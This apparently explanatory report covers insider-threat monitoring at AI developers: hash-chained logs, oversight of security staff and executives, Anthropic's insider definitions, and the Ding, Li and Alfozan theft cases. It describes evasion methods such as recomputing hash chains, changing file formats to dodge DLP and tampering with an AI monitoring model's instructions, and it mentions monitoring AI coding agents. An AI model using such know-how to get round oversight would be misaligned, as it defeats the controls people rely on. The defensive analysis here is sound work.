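An administrator may be able to edit the server's own logs. The usual defense is to copy each entry within seconds to a separate store, run by a different team, where nothing can be changed or deleted until a set date. Before doing anything wrong, an administrator could also stop the server from sending entries, so the server should send a short signal every minute and the store should raise an alert if one doesn't arrive. The drawback for privacy is that if a log picks up someone's password or medical details by accident, the company can't remove them from the store until the set date.

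A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to a log. It uses a hash function, like the ones that turn confidential files into short codes for exact matching. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Suppose a log records the cap on outbound data in megabits per second. On Monday somebody sets the cap to 10. On Tuesday night an administrator raises it to 10,000 for 15 minutes, long enough to send out a terabyte, and then sets it back to 10. We can use a hash function simple enough to calculate by hand, which adds the new cap to 13 times the previous hash and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so we use 0.

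| Entry | Cap | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 + 13 × 0 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 + 13 × 10 = 10,130, so 130 | 10 + 13 × 10 = 140 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 + 13 × 130 = 1,700, so 700 | 10 + 13 × 140 = 1,830, so 830 |

To hide the theft, the administrator changes the second entry from 10,000 to 10. Anyone who recalculates that entry's hash now gets 140, but the log still has 130. If he also changes the 130 to 140, the third entry's hash is wrong, because it should now be 830 instead of 700.

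He can get around this by recalculating every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log. The altered log is then consistent, and only someone who kept the old final hash, 700, can tell that it has changed. The company therefore has to keep sending the latest hash to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. If it sends the hash once an hour, he can still rewrite the entries made since the last hash was sent.

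Our hash function is easy to cheat. Changing 10,000 to 1,000 would give the same last three digits, so nobody would notice. With a real hash function, finding a substitute like this is practically impossible. Even then, a hash chain shows only that someone changed the log, so investigators need the separate copy to find out what the original entry was.

Anthropic uses a related technique on its models' output. By October 2026 it was signing all of its internal token traffic, attaching codes that no longer match if somebody alters the text. The company wants to confirm that a reply came from a particular set of weights. The signatures had already caught one very rare, harmless error. This suggests that a developer can check large amounts of internal data for tampering, but Anthropic describes the signing as a protection for models, and administrators' logs may work quite differently.

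Administrators who can't edit a log may still be able to edit the software that writes it. In May 2025, Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security systems. It also required authors to sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it hard to submit a change under a colleague's name.

A company can also give fewer people this kind of access. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a possible pilot in which everyone, including researchers, would use models only through an interface, without direct access to the raw weights. The pilot was one of several candidates for ambitious security projects in February 2026, but Anthropic chose two others.

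### Security staff

The US Justice Department prosecuted Nickolas Sharp for stealing data from his employer, the network-equipment company Ubiquiti. Sharp had access to the company's cloud systems and worked on the response to his own theft. An insider in that position can find out what the investigators know and try to direct suspicion at someone else. To reduce this risk, a company can check who had access to the stolen data before it chooses the investigators, and give an outside firm a copy of the logs on the first day of the investigation. Excluding people who had access is harder at a small company, where they may be the only ones who understand the affected systems. They can still explain the systems to the investigators without handling the evidence.

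Security staff can also misuse the monitoring system for reasons unrelated to theft, so the system should log every search, including who made it, whom it was about and which case it was for. Suppose an analyst makes 40 searches in a week, and 38 match her open cases. The other two are for her own name and her ex-boyfriend's messages. She may have searched for her own name to find out whether anyone suspected her, and the search for his messages is probably an abuse of her access. Someone outside the security team, such as an internal auditor, should hold the logs so that she can't delete these entries.

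Somebody then has to watch the auditor. The security team can do this by monitoring the auditor's laptop like any other, so there is no need for an endless series of watchers. The auditor, in turn, can see the analysts' searches but can't read employees' messages. Because each has some power to catch the other, a thief would need help from both.

It also helps to separate control of the alert rules from access to the data. One team writes the rules, and another reads the alerts and the logs behind them. If a 500 MB download triggers an alert, for example, the rule writers can't see who has been downloading 490 MB, and the analysts who can see those downloads can't raise the threshold. The analysts will still learn a lot about the rules from the alerts they receive, so a company might keep a few rules secret from them.

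Software can compare the active rules with the last approved version every night. An auditor can also simulate a theft every month and check that the alert arrives. The auditor should use a different account each time, because a dishonest employee may have switched off a rule for only one person.

An analyst can also protect a thief by marking real alerts as false alarms. The FDIC was especially exposed to this when it made one person responsible for every alert about removable media. Rotating analysts between groups of employees limits how long an analyst can protect any one employee, though each new analyst needs time to learn what is normal for the group.

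A company can also have a second analyst recheck a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes ten alerts about an accomplice. If the company rechecks 5 percent of closed alerts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If it rechecks 20 percent, the chance rises to 89 percent. With about 1,300 alerts a year, as in the earlier example, rechecking 20 percent means about one alert each working day. That seems well worth the effort, as long as the second analyst doesn't just copy the first one's conclusion.

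Rechecking by colleagues works less well if the whole team has the same bad habits. The US Commerce Department unit behind the allegedly "race-based" investigations, for example, needed outside review. An outsider could have compared how often the unit opened cases on different groups and how often it found anything in those cases.

AI developers hire outsiders to check their security. Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside audits of its early designs had produced important suggestions, and that it would continue to use outside testers to simulate attacks. These audits and tests can find weak controls, but a company would need a different kind of review to find an analyst who has been reading colleagues' messages.

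### Executives

Executives often have good reasons to want less monitoring. Their messages may discuss a merger, a complaint about a manager or advice from the company's lawyers, and a security analyst shouldn't be able to read all of that. Executives also travel often and may let assistants use their accounts, which makes their activity look unusual and triggers false alarms. Repeated false alarms can tempt security staff to add an executive to a list of people the software ignores.

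Some exemptions for other staff have similar reasons. Anthropic says a fairly small minority of employees had opted out of a monitor for Claude Code, its coding agent. Some of them used Claude Code with customers' data and needed privacy protections that the monitor couldn't yet provide. That monitor was mainly meant to catch misbehavior by the AI, but a monitor for people would have the same problem.

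An executive's exemption from monitoring is harder to refuse, because the head of security may report to the person asking. It is also harder to end, because few people want to tell their boss that they will resume recording her laptop. A company can make both easier by requiring every exemption to have a written reason, an expiry date and an approver who doesn't work for the person exempted. It can also narrow the exemption. An executive's legal correspondence may need protection from analysts, but that is no reason to stop recording whether she copies files to a USB drive.

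Monitoring an executive's own devices may miss the most serious misuse. A chief executive who wants a copy of the weights can tell an administrator to make one, and the file never has to be on the executive's laptop. The approval system therefore has to apply the same rules to everyone, so that a copy ordered by the chief executive still needs a second person's approval. That person may still approve the request because of who made it.

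No subordinate can safely review a chief executive's activity. The board of directors can, if the executive takes no part in the review, and it could work like this:

1. The system sends any alert about a senior executive to an outside security firm instead of the company's own analysts.
2. The firm checks simple facts, such as whether the files went to an approved destination.
3. If it can't find an innocent explanation, it reports to a board committee with no executives on it.
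4. The committee decides whether anyone may read the executive's messages, and outside lawyers first remove those that the law protects.

Reviewing alerts about executives would take little work. Ten executives who each work 250 days a year work 2,500 days in total, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per working day would produce two or three false alerts a year. Even if travel made the rate ten times as high, the firm would have only about 25 to check.

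Each of these outsiders has weaknesses. Board committees have the authority to act, but they meet rarely and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. If the founder controls most of the votes, the directors may also owe their seats to the founder. Outside auditors usually check a sample of records against a written procedure, so they can miss a spoken order. Outside lawyers can investigate confidentially, but they need to be working for the committee. If they are hired by a general counsel who reports to the chief executive, they may be investigating the person who decides whether to hire them again.

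There is little public evidence that AI developers review individual executives in this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, includes related measures. The policy covers catastrophic risks from AI, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying it out. Staff can report violations anonymously, either to this officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on reported violations, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

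These measures let employees go around one powerful person, which is useful if an executive orders something improper. But they depend on somebody noticing and complaining, and the policy doesn't assign anyone to check what executives download or whom they exempt. Under an earlier plan, from October 2024, an Executive Risk Council was to oversee Anthropic's security programs (Anthropic, 2026). Executives were going to sponsor the council, so it wouldn't have been an independent check on them.

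Outsiders with enough access can publicly disagree with a company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report with the help of non-public material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. A board could use a similar arrangement to review executives' exemptions, though the reviewers would need raw logs instead of a written argument.

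### Who counts as an insider at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version effective May 14, 2025, distinguished basic insiders, who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process model weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access or can request temporary access. The security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, covered threats from basic insiders but not from sophisticated insiders or anyone working for a foreign government.

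The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition doesn't mention skill. A careless administrator with access to the right servers counts as a sophisticated insider, even if a brilliant hacker in another department counts as a basic one. The standard therefore left out the people who could most easily steal the weights. Controls such as second-person approval still applied to them, but Anthropic did not claim that these would be enough.

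The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision. The main reason it gave in its change log was that the standard was meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons such as biological ones. Those people would be more likely to get around the safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its restrictions, than with stolen weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought that excluding those employees barely affected the risk.

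That argument is weaker than it looks, because a single employee could give everyone an unguarded model by posting the weights online. It also doesn't address a rival that wants the weights for commercial reasons, although the same standard included a commitment to protect against corporate espionage.

Anthropic's models run in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued there that a senior executive at one of these companies could order changes to access logs or redirect a server, and that a competent team with physical access could then extract the weights. Since the policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, he concluded that Anthropic was probably violating it. He thought an attempt was unlikely, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider it worth the risk within a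 year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all of its cloud environments and hadn't made exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, said that the May 2025 change had put this threat outside the policy. He counted people at partner companies as insiders, citing CISA's definition, which covers anyone with authorized access. Habryka objected that this could make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, when he and others had expected 50 to 100.

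Karnofsky said he had taken the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to the systems that process them. On his reading, the promise still covered a technician at a partner's data center who could reach the machines but had no authorization. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he didn't know all the details. He also said he would push for clearer wording.

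The two sides never agreed on how hard the theft would be. One commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. People who had read the policy closely also disagreed about whom it covered, so the policy was a poor basis for deciding whom to monitor.

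Another comment in the same discussion raised a problem that doesn't depend on the cloud companies. Outside criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account. If the exclusion covers a large share of Anthropic's technical staff, the company may not be well protected against criminals who use those people's accounts, even though the standard covers organized cybercrime.

The February 2026 Risk Report still excluded sophisticated insiders, but for a different reason. In 2025 Anthropic had argued that the risk didn't justify the protection. Now it said that defending against them required "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", which suggests that it couldn't yet provide that protection.

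Anthropic recommends much stronger protection once AI could replace a developer's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. At that point, the developer should be able to argue convincingly that its models wouldn't make it much easier for even malicious insiders with the most access to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require internal barriers, controls or monitoring for everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It mainly addresses people misusing or secretly modifying models, though many of the same controls would help against theft.

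The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the recommendation and read the new policy as requiring protection against insiders. According to the Risk Report from the same month, that protection was only against unsophisticated insiders.

Anthropic plans to have AI read far more of its internal records. By January 1, 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by people and AI systems. Anthropic had also considered trials of continuous vetting for employees in high-risk roles and of software that learns what normal activity looks like. Neither was among the two security projects it started in April 2026, although it may have pursued them elsewhere.

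ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's next report, notes that offline monitoring, which reviews activity after it happens, still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive groups of servers. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post dated August 31, that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced AI agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An administrator trying to evade monitoring would probably look for the uses that it still didn't cover.

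Using AI to read the records also creates a new kind of privileged user. Someone who trains the monitoring model, or can edit its instructions, might be able to make it ignore her activity. A company could reduce this risk by having another team keep an approved copy of the model and its instructions, and by regularly testing whether the version in use still flags a staged theft from her account.

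## How thefts at AI companies were noticed or missed

A staged theft tests one control on one day. Only a few public cases at AI developers show how well monitoring works against real insiders, and three of them have dates for both when the suspected conduct began and when it was discovered. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, formerly of Google, of stealing trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder. He has pleaded not guilty and hasn't yet gone to trial.

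Most public information about these cases comes from prosecutors and the companies. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so both have a reason to describe the company's monitoring favorably.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers, which gave him access to confidential documents about their chips and systems. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he periodically uploaded this material to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023, more than 1,000 files in all. The jury could convict him without accepting every one of the prosecutors' dates.

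Google already had many of the usual controls. DLP software monitored and logged some transfers in and out of the network, and the company also logged uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It collected badge scans, sign-in addresses and two-factor records in one database, where software and analysts looked for suspicious activity. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account signed in from another, the security team received an "Impossible Location Signal".

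Google didn't discover the uploads for 19 months, partly because Ding first moved the contents into a different kind of file. The Justice Department said this evaded Google's DLP, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. Changing the format alone shouldn't prevent a match with a fingerprint of the text, because the words stay the same, so Google's software probably wasn't comparing these uploads with confidential documents. The destination may also have helped him, because a tool that checks only addresses could fail to distinguish uploads to a personal account on Google's own cloud service from the company's normal traffic.

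Ding was also working for other companies. In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of a Chinese startup emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. From late October, Ding spent almost five months in China, where he met investors for the startup. By the end of May 2023, he had also founded his own company. He told Google about neither company, although his contract prohibited outside work related to Google's business.

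Google first caught Ding over a different set of files, which he uploaded to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while he was in China again. By December 8 Google had noticed the uploads, and one of its investigators questioned him. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement saying that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything from Google that wasn't public.

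The explanation was plausible, since many honest engineers want a record of their work. But Google could have checked it against its own logs, which still contained the earlier uploads. According to the indictment, it did so three weeks later. In the meantime, Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 and resigned on December 26. According to the US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which would have been after he signed the statement that he had deleted everything.

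Google discovered the uploads through information from outside its monitoring. On about December 29, 587 days after the first upload and 241 days after the last, it learned that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a startup at an investor conference in Beijing on November 24. The indictment doesn't identify who told the company. Google then suspended his network access, remotely locked his laptop and searched his past activity, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

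The search worked only because Google had kept its logs for so long. With 90 days of logs, investigators could have gone back to September 30, 2023, and would have found only the December upload that Ding had already explained. With a year of logs, they would have missed the first seven months of the theft.

Investigators also watched footage from the entrance to Ding's building. It showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on December 4, 6 and 8, when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be in the office. As a result, Google's badge records showed Ding in the office on the day the company questioned him about the upload. The false scans could have triggered the location alert if he signed in from a Chinese address on any of those days, but the indictment doesn't mention such an alert. Nobody had a reason to check the footage until the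 end of the month.

The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight. Estimates of the loss then grew from more than 500 files in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to more than 1,000 in the later indictment. The Wire China puts the alleged total at over 1,200 documents and more than 14,000 pages, while the evidence at trial concerned more than 2,000 pages. These counts partly measure different things, but a company that has just discovered a theft should probably treat its first estimate as a minimum.

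The jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying he saw no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Mint and NDTV articles published after the ruling still described the theft as being for China.

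The trade-secret convictions stand, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. That article also reports a $25,000 fine, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the amount as $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

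### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI alleges that Li uploaded confidential material in July 2025 and that the company found out on August 11 by reviewing its logs. The delay would then be less than six weeks, far shorter than Google's. Mint reports that the engineer xAI sued went to OpenAI.

If xAI's account is right, this case comes closest of the three to what monitoring is supposed to do, because xAI found the upload through its own records, without outside help. But the review found it a few weeks later, much too late to stop someone from reading the copy. xAI's account is also only one side of a civil lawsuit. Lawsuits like this may become more common as staff move between AI companies. Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs.

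### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the complaint, someone plugged a thumb-sized recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room on about September 28, 2026, and OpenAI found the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, on September 30. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* reports these details. OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check, according to *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting.

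OpenAI left the case open for several days to find out who would come back. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the complaint, reports that the company put a camera in the room, which filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on October 5. That day he also left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff found a similar recorder in it, along with his wallet and identity card. Footage from September also showed him near the conference room eight times, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him that day.

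OpenAI said it used its own models to identify the device and where it came from. However, a camera showed a person returning to the hiding place, and a bag contained a second recorder and his identity card. Both would have been strong leads without any AI.

The complaint also alleges that between August 17 and September 16 he asked an internal AI tool when meeting rooms were free, where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff, and which meetings a particular room had that day. In later filings, prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. According to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*, investigators also found that a chatbot account associated with his spouse contained questions about building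 and hiding recorders. OpenAI's staff monitoring wouldn't normally cover a spouse's account.

The first of the alleged questions came 44 days before OpenAI found the recorder, but it may not have looked like a warning at the time. Engineers often ask which rooms are free. If 2 percent of a 3,000-person company asked about a room's schedule in a month, that would be 60 people. Questions about a foreign ministry's visit would be rarer, but Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and had hosted a round table that the Saudi minister attended, so an analyst could easily have found an innocent reason for his interest. The questions became much more informative after OpenAI found the recorder and could connect them with it.

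The recording now appears to have gone unnoticed for longer than the two days indicated in the complaint. In November, prosecutors said they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on his personal laptop, including dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If that is right, he had been recording for at least three weeks when OpenAI found the device, and September 28 was just the most recent time someone had put it there. Prosecutors also allege that he made AI transcripts, uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and photographed a document marked confidential, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

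OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The later allegations don't contradict this, because they concern conversations, which OpenAI did not list.

Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character". He emphasized in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026) that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent. He regretted the attention to where Alfozan came from, saying that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything". Alfozan's lawyers have since described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

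By late November, prosecutors had told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, although one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. On November 24, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The trial is set to begin on January 20, and the defense plans to ask for a delay, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The maximum sentence is five years.

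### What insiders exploit and what still shows

If the allegations are true, these cases involve several weaknesses that an engineer who understands monitoring could recognize, though each leaves some other sign.

An insider can change a file's form so that software no longer recognizes the content, but the transfer is still visible, with an account name, a time and a destination. Google found Ding's uploads from these details once it looked, so an alert for any large collection of files going to a personal account might have caught them in 2022, though it would also have raised many false alarms about family photos and tax returns.

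Monitoring software does not cover some channels, such as speech in a meeting room. But somebody still has to install a recorder and usually collect it. How long it stays undiscovered depends on how often staff check the room. If they check every 30 days and always find any device that is there, a recorder left in place goes undiscovered for 15 days on average. It can last longer if the insider knows the schedule, so checks should come at irregular times.

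Copying files slowly keeps any single day from looking unusual, but the total keeps growing. Ding uploaded an average of about three files a day over 346 days. If he had kept an even pace, a running count of his uploads would have passed 100 files in five weeks.

Theft can look like ordinary work when the thief's job already involves the secrets. Aviv Nahum, whose startup sells insider-risk software, told the Wall Street Journal that companies tend to verify people's identities and then trust what they do, which can miss threats that develop over time. Prosecutors say Ding began stealing three years after he joined, so a check at hiring would have found nothing. The remaining warning signs were activities that conflicted with his job, including a second employer, investor meetings and a public presentation. A company can ask staff to declare outside jobs and look into contradictions without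 reading their private messages.

Company tools record nothing once the material is on a personal laptop or in a private account. Investigators may still have logs from before it left, if the insider couldn't tamper with them, and signs that someone is using it, such as a rival's pitch that resembles the company's work. They can then get a warrant to search the laptop or account. In January 2024, the FBI found the files still in Ding's account, 20 months after the first upload.

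### The thefts nobody found

This list leaves out thieves who were never caught, so it makes thieves look more careless than they are. Suppose ten careless and ten careful insiders steal from AI companies, and the companies catch eight of the careless ones and one of the careful ones. Eight of the nine known thieves would be careless, although careful people committed half of the thefts. Monitoring designed around those nine cases would mostly target the kind of thief that companies already catch.

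Ding was probably a careless thief. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he described it as systematic and brazen. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because someone can collect files methodically and still do little to avoid being noticed later. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that Ding had been unusually blatant in advertising Google's software in China. If Ding had quietly used the same files at a rival, there would have been no investor conference for Google to hear about.

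The known delays probably also understate how long thefts go unnoticed, because thefts that take longer to discover enter the record later. If an engineer began stealing in January 2026 and went unnoticed for as long as Ding did, the company wouldn't find out until August 2027. Any list made before then would leave out that theft but include the ones from 2026 that were discovered quickly.

Searching some staff more thoroughly than others can also skew the nationalities among known cases, just as it can exaggerate the risk from departing staff. Both men facing criminal charges were born abroad, and Mint reports that several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals by AI and technology companies a security vulnerability. Suppose foreign nationals commit half of all thefts, and investigators detect 60 percent of those but only 20 percent of the rest because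 they search foreign staff more thoroughly. Foreign nationals would account for three quarters of known thefts, which would seem to justify the extra searching. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether this has happened at AI companies, but the possibility is a good reason not to decide whom to monitor based on the nationalities in those cases.

Some thefts that companies notice may also never become public, because a company may prefer to dismiss someone quietly if a lawsuit would embarrass it or reveal more about the secret. Public accusations can be wrong, so a list of public cases may include someone who stole nothing.

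The cases are much better evidence of particular weaknesses than of how common theft is. One example is enough to show that a signed promise can be false or that someone can scan another person's badge. The table has separate rows for Ding's two sets of uploads and for the two accounts of when Alfozan's recording began, because the delays differ so much. Outcomes are as of late November 2026.

| Case | What left the company, or allegedly did | Began | How and when the company noticed | Delay | Outcome |
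|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, main uploads | More than 1,000 files on AI chips and data centers | May 21, 2022 | Learned of his investor pitch, then searched logs, about December 29, 2023 | 19 months | Convicted of trade-secret theft, sentenced to a year minus a day, appealing |
| Ding, later upload | Additional files | December 2, 2023 | Detected the upload by December 8, 2023 | Up to 6 days | Google accepted a signed statement that he had deleted everything |
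| Li | Confidential material (alleged) | July 2025 (alleged) | Log review, August 11, 2025 | Under 6 weeks | Civil lawsuit by xAI |
| Alfozan, original complaint | Conversations in an executive conference room (alleged) | About September 28, 2026 (alleged) | Routine check of the room, September 30, 2026 | About 2 days | Pleaded not guilty, bail granted, trial set for January 20 |
| Alfozan, November filing | Recordings of dozens of meetings (alleged) | Early September 2026 (alleged) | The same check, with the recordings found on his laptop later | 3 to 4 weeks | The same case |

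## Effects of monitoring on stress, trust and performance

Almost none of the employees a company monitors will ever steal anything, and the known thefts provide no evidence of how monitoring affects the rest. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to record and analyze how people do their jobs. Most of this research took place in call centers, offices and laboratory experiments with students. On average, the studies link monitoring with slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction, and find no clear change in performance.

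### Two analyses of the evidence

In 2022, two research teams published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into an average. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues) covered 94 samples with 23,461 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar) covered 70 samples from 63 studies.

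Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive correlation between monitoring and stress means that monitored people tend to be more stressed, and 0 means there is no such tendency.

Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found higher stress among monitored workers whatever form the monitoring took. An earlier draft by the same team, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), used 73 samples with 17,512 people. Its figures are provisional, since the published version has 21 more samples. The table compares the draft's averages with those of Siegel and colleagues. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, a rough guide to how far off each average could be.

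| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Draft by Ravid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17), 34 samples, 8,194 people | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23), 21 samples, 3,467 people |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04), 16 samples, 3,258 people | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08), 11 samples, 3,044 people |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03), 32 samples, 9,497 people | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12), 37 samples, 6,304 people |
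| Rule-breaking | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16), 11 samples, 2,815 people | No figure |
| Feeling that privacy has been invaded | No figure | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64), 4 samples, 1,689 people |

Monitored people are more stressed in both sets of figures, but only Siegel and colleagues found a drop in job satisfaction. The draft also reported a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and task performance, meaning performance of a person's main duties. After including more studies, the same team concluded there was no evidence of an improvement. The largest correlation in the table is with a sense of lost privacy, but it comes from only four samples, and the true value could be much smaller.

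The teams probably used many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024), a review by one of Siegel's co-authors, reaches similar conclusions and suggests that the averages may be small because opposite effects cancel out.

There is less evidence on trust. The draft gives no separate average for it, and the averages for fairness and commitment to the employer are close to zero with wide ranges. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, summarized 217 public comments in *Digital Surveillance of Workers*. According to the technology news site The Stack, unions commented that surveillance may make workers feel distrusted and lower their morale. The unions may well be right, but public comments can't show how many workers feel this way.

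### What a correlation of 0.1 means

Suppose an AI developer monitors half of its staff, and the correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11. Monitored employees are then about 0.22 standard deviations more stressed, on average, than unmonitored ones. If stress follows a bell curve, about 54 percent of monitored staff have above-average stress, compared with 46 percent of the others. Monitoring accounts for only about 1 percent (0.11²) of the variation in stress among staff, so a manager couldn't reliably tell who was monitored from how stressed they seemed.

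A small rise in average stress can have a larger effect on the number of people who are severely stressed. Suppose 5 percent of unmonitored staff are stressed enough to need help. If monitoring causes the whole difference in stress between monitored and unmonitored staff, about 7.7 percent of monitored staff would need help. In a company of 5,000, monitoring everyone would then raise the number who need help from 250 to about 386.

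Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects probably become serious over years of daily monitoring. That is plausible, but people might also get used to being monitored, and few studies follow anyone long enough to find out.

It also isn't certain that monitoring causes the stress. In the laboratory studies that Siegel and colleagues reviewed, where researchers usually decided whom to monitor, the correlation with stress was 0.00. In the workplace studies it was 0.16, but nearly all of those compared people whose employers had already decided whom to monitor. Employers monitor call centers heavily, for example, and answering calls all day may be stressful even without monitoring. But a laboratory study could easily miss a real effect, because a student who spends five minutes putting pegs in a box has no job to lose.

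The correlation between monitoring and stress also varies a lot between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation has a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies. If the true correlations follow a bell curve around 0.11, monitored people would be less stressed than others in about 27 percent of settings.

### Do monitored people break more rules?

The rule-breaking in the table includes wasting time online, deliberately working slowly and mistreating colleagues. The positive correlation doesn't prove that monitoring makes people behave worse, because an employer that already has trouble with its staff has more reason to monitor them.

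Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) describe two studies in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, which they also published in an academic paper, *Stripped of Agency*. In the first, they surveyed more than 100 US employees, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment.

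The survey has the same problem with cause and effect, so the researchers followed it with an experiment. They gave another 200 US employees a series of tasks, told half that they would be under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who were told this cheated more. Their employers' reasons for monitoring can't explain the difference, because the researchers chose whom to tell.

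Thiel and colleagues think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for what they do. People usually follow rules both because they fear punishment and because they think they should. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. At an AI developer, an engineer might stop checking whom she sends files to because she assumes DLP software will block anything important.

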